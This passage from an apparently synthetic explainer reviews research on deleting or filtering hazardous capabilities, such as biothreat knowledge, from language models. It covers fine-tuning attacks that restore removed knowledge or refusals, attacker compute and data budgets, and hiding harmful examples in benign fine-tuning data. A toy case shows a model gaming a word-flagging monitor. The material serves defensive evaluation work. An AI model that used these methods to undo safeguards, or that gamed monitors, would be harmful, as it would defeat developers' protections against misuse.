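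In all these experiments, labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of document, such as virology papers in Portuguese, and the module might not respond to a type it has never been trained on. Ward and colleagues tested this kind of error in six toy tasks. In one, a small model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor never flagged "indeed". Penalising the flagged words taught the model to say "indeed" every time. With gradient masking, training on the flagged words also suppressed the unflagged one. But "actually" and "indeed" are close substitutes, and two documents on the same subject can differ much more.

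### Text that belongs to several subjects

Routing by label also assumes that each piece of text has one subject. Wang and Lei (2026), in *SpecDrop*, found that routing made no measurable difference to performance when text did not have a single subject. They divided a network into parallel branches and assigned each category of data to one of them. The assigned branch had a large fixed weight in the output and the others had smaller ones, so the other branches received weaker but nonzero gradients.

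Routing raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, where each photograph belongs to one broad category, from 63.1% to 79.2%. Some of the gain came from telling the network the category at test time, and an ordinary network did even better when it could use the category to rule out answers. On text from seven sources, such as web pages and code, perplexity was 45.38 with routing and 45.28 without, a difference within the noise. Wang and Lei suggest this is because text mixes subjects. When they grouped passages by meaning, 56% of their 512-token chunks contained more than one group. Routing also gave no benefit when they fine-tuned a language model on 20 groups of tasks with LoRA adapters.

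This is a reason for caution about deletable modules, but it doesn't refute the approach, because GRAM needs routing to put the capability in one place, not to improve the complete model, which is what perplexity measures. Routing partly achieved this in Wang and Lei's text model. For 94% of the sources tested, removing the assigned branch did the most harm, compared with 6% without routing. Their routing was also gentle, with basic weights of 0.6 for the assigned branch and 0.4 for the others, so the other branches received about two thirds as much gradient from each document. They did not fine-tune a model after removing a branch, so it is unknown whether performance on the source would have recovered quickly.

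Text that mixes topics is still a problem for deletion. If a general medical article contains two paragraphs on how a virus spreads, labelling the article "medicine" sends those paragraphs to the shared weights, and labelling it "virology" sends the rest to a module that may be deleted. Roland and colleagues largely avoided this problem by labelling whole collections, such as virology papers from one archive.

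Even perfect labels would not help where the capabilities overlap. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which require much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. Removing all of that knowledge makes the model useless to biologists, but removing only the part specific to weapons leaves most of what an attacker needs to relearn that part.

In the Wikipedia experiment, Selective Gradient Masking also weakened the model on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, where it performed only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. The equivalent reduction was 67% for strict filtering, which removed the articles on those subjects, and 7% for weak filtering, which kept them all. Even weak filtering reduced performance because some of what a model knows about medicine comes from reading about biology.

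## What should count as durable removal

Several of these methods made a capability about as slow to relearn as data filtering did. Whether that is slow enough depends on why someone wants the capability removed, and researchers apply different standards.

Under the relative standard, removal is complete if the pruned model relearns the capability no faster than a model never trained on it would learn it. Under the absolute standard, removal is durable if restoring the capability would take more than an attacker's stated budget. Under the trace standard, removal is complete only if no test can detect anything the model learned from the forget set, however quickly it relearns the capability.

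The relative standard suits a fact like a patient's blood type. Anyone who can retrain the model on the medical record already has the record, so the developer only has to ensure that the model adds nothing to it. The absolute standard better suits knowledge about making a virus more dangerous, because the harm is the same whether an attacker restores deleted knowledge or teaches it to the model from scratch. The trace standard matters most when the law limits what a model may store, even in a form that nobody has yet been able to extract.

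### Filtered models under attack

A model trained on perfectly filtered data meets the relative standard by definition, because it is the comparator, but it can still learn the missing material later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much fine-tuning this takes.

They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

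The models answered the biology questions from WMDP in two formats. In one, they saw all four options together. In the other, they rated each option separately and so couldn't compare them. Guessing would score 25% in both.

| Training data | Options together | Options rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
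| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

*Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI project, then fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the WMDP collection for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. According to the summary on EleutherAI's blog, every model improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. A model protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the activations for harmful text, returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

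EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack. By that rule, a model that scores just one point lower would pass. The group distinguishes this from robustness against any amount of good data, which it does not expect filtering to provide.

Real filters also miss some documents, so a filtered model only approximates one that never trained on the target material. In a test that included web documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, and 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The missed documents may give the filtered model a small head start, which makes the relative standard slightly easier to meet.

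### What an attacker can afford

The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 chip-hours on the similar H100, so the attack used roughly 0.2% as much chip time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A budget should therefore give the number of distinct tokens as well as the number of passes through them. Roland and colleagues' attack, with 200 passes over 0.5 million tokens, processed up to a third as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues' attack. But O'Brien and colleagues made two passes over about 150 million tokens,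 almost 300 times as much distinct text.

Durability also depends on the data used for fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered models with 3 billion weights, scoring each by the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. On viral proteins, the filtered model started 0.116 below the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning both on a mixture of viral and other measurements left a gap of 0.063, but training the filtered model on the withheld data closed the gap. Filtering might therefore stop an attacker who has only a few measurements, but not one who can download the missing data.

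A model can also exceed the relative standard, as the suppressed models in *DETER* did. The paper reports how many medical tokens an attacker needs to reach the unfiltered model's loss, both as a count and as a multiple of what a filtered model of the same size needs. Readers can therefore compare the count with the absolute standard and the multiple with the relative one.

### Larger models can know more and still fall further behind

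The two standards can even lead to opposite conclusions as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, as training compute increases, loss on a filtered subject falls more slowly for filtered models than for ordinary ones. Suppose the ordinary model's loss is 4C^(−0.10) and the filtered model's is 4C^(−0.08), where C is training compute in arbitrary units.

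| Compute | Ordinary model's loss | Filtered model's loss | Compute an ordinary model needs to match the filtered one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 6.3 (63%) |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 251 (25%) |

The filtered model's loss falls with scale, from 3.33 to 2.30, so the large filtered model predicts text on the forbidden subject much better than the small model that had nothing removed. Removal still looks better with scale when the filtered model is measured against an ordinary model with the same compute, because by that measure it falls from 63% to 25%. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in their modular models. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models learn more about the specific subject.

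The percentage is the right figure for judging how well a removal method works. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do after an attack, and a low percentage may still be too much if the model is very capable.

### Traces that relearning speed can miss

Relearning speed depends on how a network's weights are arranged as well as on what they contain. An attention head calculates how much to attend to each word by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the products and the model's answers unchanged, but it can change how fast fine-tuning proceeds.

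The earlier two-weight model f = a·b shows why. The pairs (2, 0.125) and (0.5, 0.5) both give an output of 0.25. With a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises the output by 0.30 for the first pair and by 0.04 for the second. Someone who tested only learning speed might conclude that the balanced pair started with less of the capability.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the query and key weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in an equivalent form changed which model relearned faster in a 293-step attack. The model that became slower gave the same answers as before, and no more of its training data had been filtered. The result covers only those runs and that attack budget, but it means that slow relearning alone doesn't prove that information has been removed.

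The same work includes a proof that a completely filtered model contains no information about the particular documents left out, provided they were drawn independently of the rest. The model could still contain a good deal of information about the subject from other documents. The proof gives the strongest guarantee available under the trace standard, and it requires knowing the training data but not inspecting the weights.

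Other work looks for traces in the finished model. In one case in *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), unlearning reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten text from 0.06 to zero. But the score of a membership-inference attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, rose from 0.915 to 1.000. Unlearning may have made the text easier to detect, perhaps because the model now avoided it so strongly.

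Failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because a better test might find a trace that this one missed. These tests also need a baseline for comparison, since a model that never read the Harry Potter books can still pick up facts about them from web pages. The trace standard is therefore useful for showing that removal has failed, but it is rarely possible to show that a pruned model has met it.

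### Which measure notices a head start

Researchers also measure relearning in different ways, and whether a model passes can depend on the measure they use. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary model has a loss of 2.0 on the forget set. A pruned model and its comparator both start at 3.0 and need 300 steps to reach 2.0.

| Fine-tuning steps | Comparator's loss | Pruned model's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
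| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The pruned model and the comparator both take 300 steps to match the ordinary model, so steps to baseline does not distinguish them. But the pruned model reaches a loss of 2.4 after 50 steps, while the comparator needs about 167, so an attacker who wanted only part of the capability would get it in less than a third of the time. Shilov and colleagues found a milder real case, in which their model and the strictly filtered one took equally long to reach baseline but had different losses for the first 150 steps.

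Measuring loss after a fixed number of steps reveals the head start at 50 steps but not at 300. It is still the most practical measure when an attack never reaches the baseline, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where steps to baseline would be reported only as "more than 10,000".

Reporting the whole curve avoids having to choose a budget. Researchers can summarise the curve by adding up how far the loss is above 2.0 over all 300 steps. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives a total of 140 for the comparator and 70 for the pruned model. The total still depends on where the curve ends, so researchers should publish the curve as well.

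Accuracy on held-out facts can show what caused the head start. If the pruned model retains only the style and vocabulary of the forget set, its loss will fall quickly while its accuracy on the held-out facts stays near chance.

However, multiple-choice accuracy can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They excluded 405 of the 1,273 questions from their main multiple-choice test because three other language models could all answer them correctly from the options alone. Their strongly filtered model scored 49% on the excluded questions and 35% on the rest.

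### Other reasons for slow relearning

A badly damaged model learns everything slowly. In Roland and colleagues' children's-story experiment, DEMix had by far the lowest compute ratio on the removed topics after the attack, at 0.30, compared with 0.87 for filtering. But its ratio on general text was only 0.25, so it was bad at writing stories in general. Comparing a damaged model with one that is equally weak on general text controls for this. Shilov and colleagues obtained such a comparison by stopping the training of their filtered models early.

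A few extreme errors can also make removal look more thorough than it is. If pruning raises the loss on 1% of tokens from 2 to 22, the average loss rises by 0.2, even if the loss on the other 99% is unchanged. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting one correction for each token in the vocabulary before comparing losses. They also checked that the remaining increase was spread over many biology tokens.

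An attack with a poorly chosen learning rate can fail against a model that is easy to retrain. In the two-weight example, the balanced pair's output rises by 0.39 in one step when the learning rate is raised from 0.1 to 0.8, and its apparent resistance disappears. Researchers should search for the best learning rate separately for each model, including the comparator. Otherwise, they may pick a rate that suits one model and mistake the resulting difference for a head start.

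Fine-tuning data that contains the test answers causes a different problem, because the model can learn those answers from the data instead of recovering them. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used a collection that included papers behind the WMDP questions. That is fair under the absolute standard, because a real attacker can train on any data. To find out what the model had kept from its original training, they would have needed to test it on facts held out of the fine-tuning data, as Deeb and Roger did.

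The comparator should also have the same architecture as the pruned model, with the same parts missing. In the earlier model with four identical inputs, the pruned network with one surviving input needed 20 steps to relearn, and a never-trained network with one input needed 22. A never-trained network with all four inputs would need only five. Compared with that network, the pruned one would seem slow to relearn because it takes four times as many steps, even though it has a slight head start over a never-trained network of its own size.

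An unfamiliar format can also make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in the training data for every model, so that none would do badly on virology papers just because of their layout. O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered model and a filtered one extra practice on multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on the biology test, so lack of practice did not explain the gap between them.

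### Proposals for a standard test

Developers tend to overestimate how long their own defences last. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a review which found that papers proposing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outside researchers tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

One proposed common test uses nine kinds of attack. For each combination of model and attack, an automatic search tries 40 settings. It keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. The limit is there because an attack can leave a model willing to answer harmful requests but too damaged to give useful help. All 21 models in the main experiment failed, including five with special defences. After the worst attack, every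 model scored above 0.74 for harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether they lack the knowledge to answer them, though they note that their software could test that too. For a pruned model, researchers would need to replace the harmfulness score with a score on the deleted capability and add a comparison model that was never trained on that capability.

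The proposals measure an attacker's budget in different units. Hossain and colleagues' 40 trials limit the search for good settings, while O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens limit the training. For its two largest models, *DETER* extends the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, compared with about 0.06% in *Deep Ignorance*. None of these budgets is an agreed minimum, and O'Brien and colleagues explicitly leave open whether theirs is enough.

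Combining the first two would take forty attacks of 34 chip-hours each, or 1,360 chip-hours, which is only about 9% of the compute needed to pretrain one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. The comparator would take far more compute because it needs a full pretraining run. A developer without the compute for that run could test on smaller models first, or use held-out facts that a model without the knowledge could only guess.

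If an attack restores the capability, the data and compute it used are an upper limit on what a real attacker would need. If every attack fails, even a thorough test shows only that those particular attacks failed, and a better one may still need little data or compute.

### Who holds the weights

A company that disables a component without deleting it, as with the sinks in the Wikipedia model, has to keep it off for every user not authorised to use it. If the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, the component must stay off during that training, and the company still has to test whether the surviving weights relearn the capability. The company can limit how much data a customer uses and check it for dangerous material, although Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can hide a small share of harmful examples in harmless data.

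A company that keeps dangerous modules for trusted users has to protect the weights from theft as carefully as it would an unrestricted model's.

Roland and colleagues suggest cutting out the dangerous modules before releasing a model's weights. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so the budget in the absolute standard should allow for future attackers with cheaper computing power and better data.

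Neither deletion nor filtering stops a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored close to chance, but with the relevant summary in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this improvement, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and summaries together.

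O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right papers could also read them without a model's help. A developer running a closed service could even use the model's ability to draw on documents it is given, by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.
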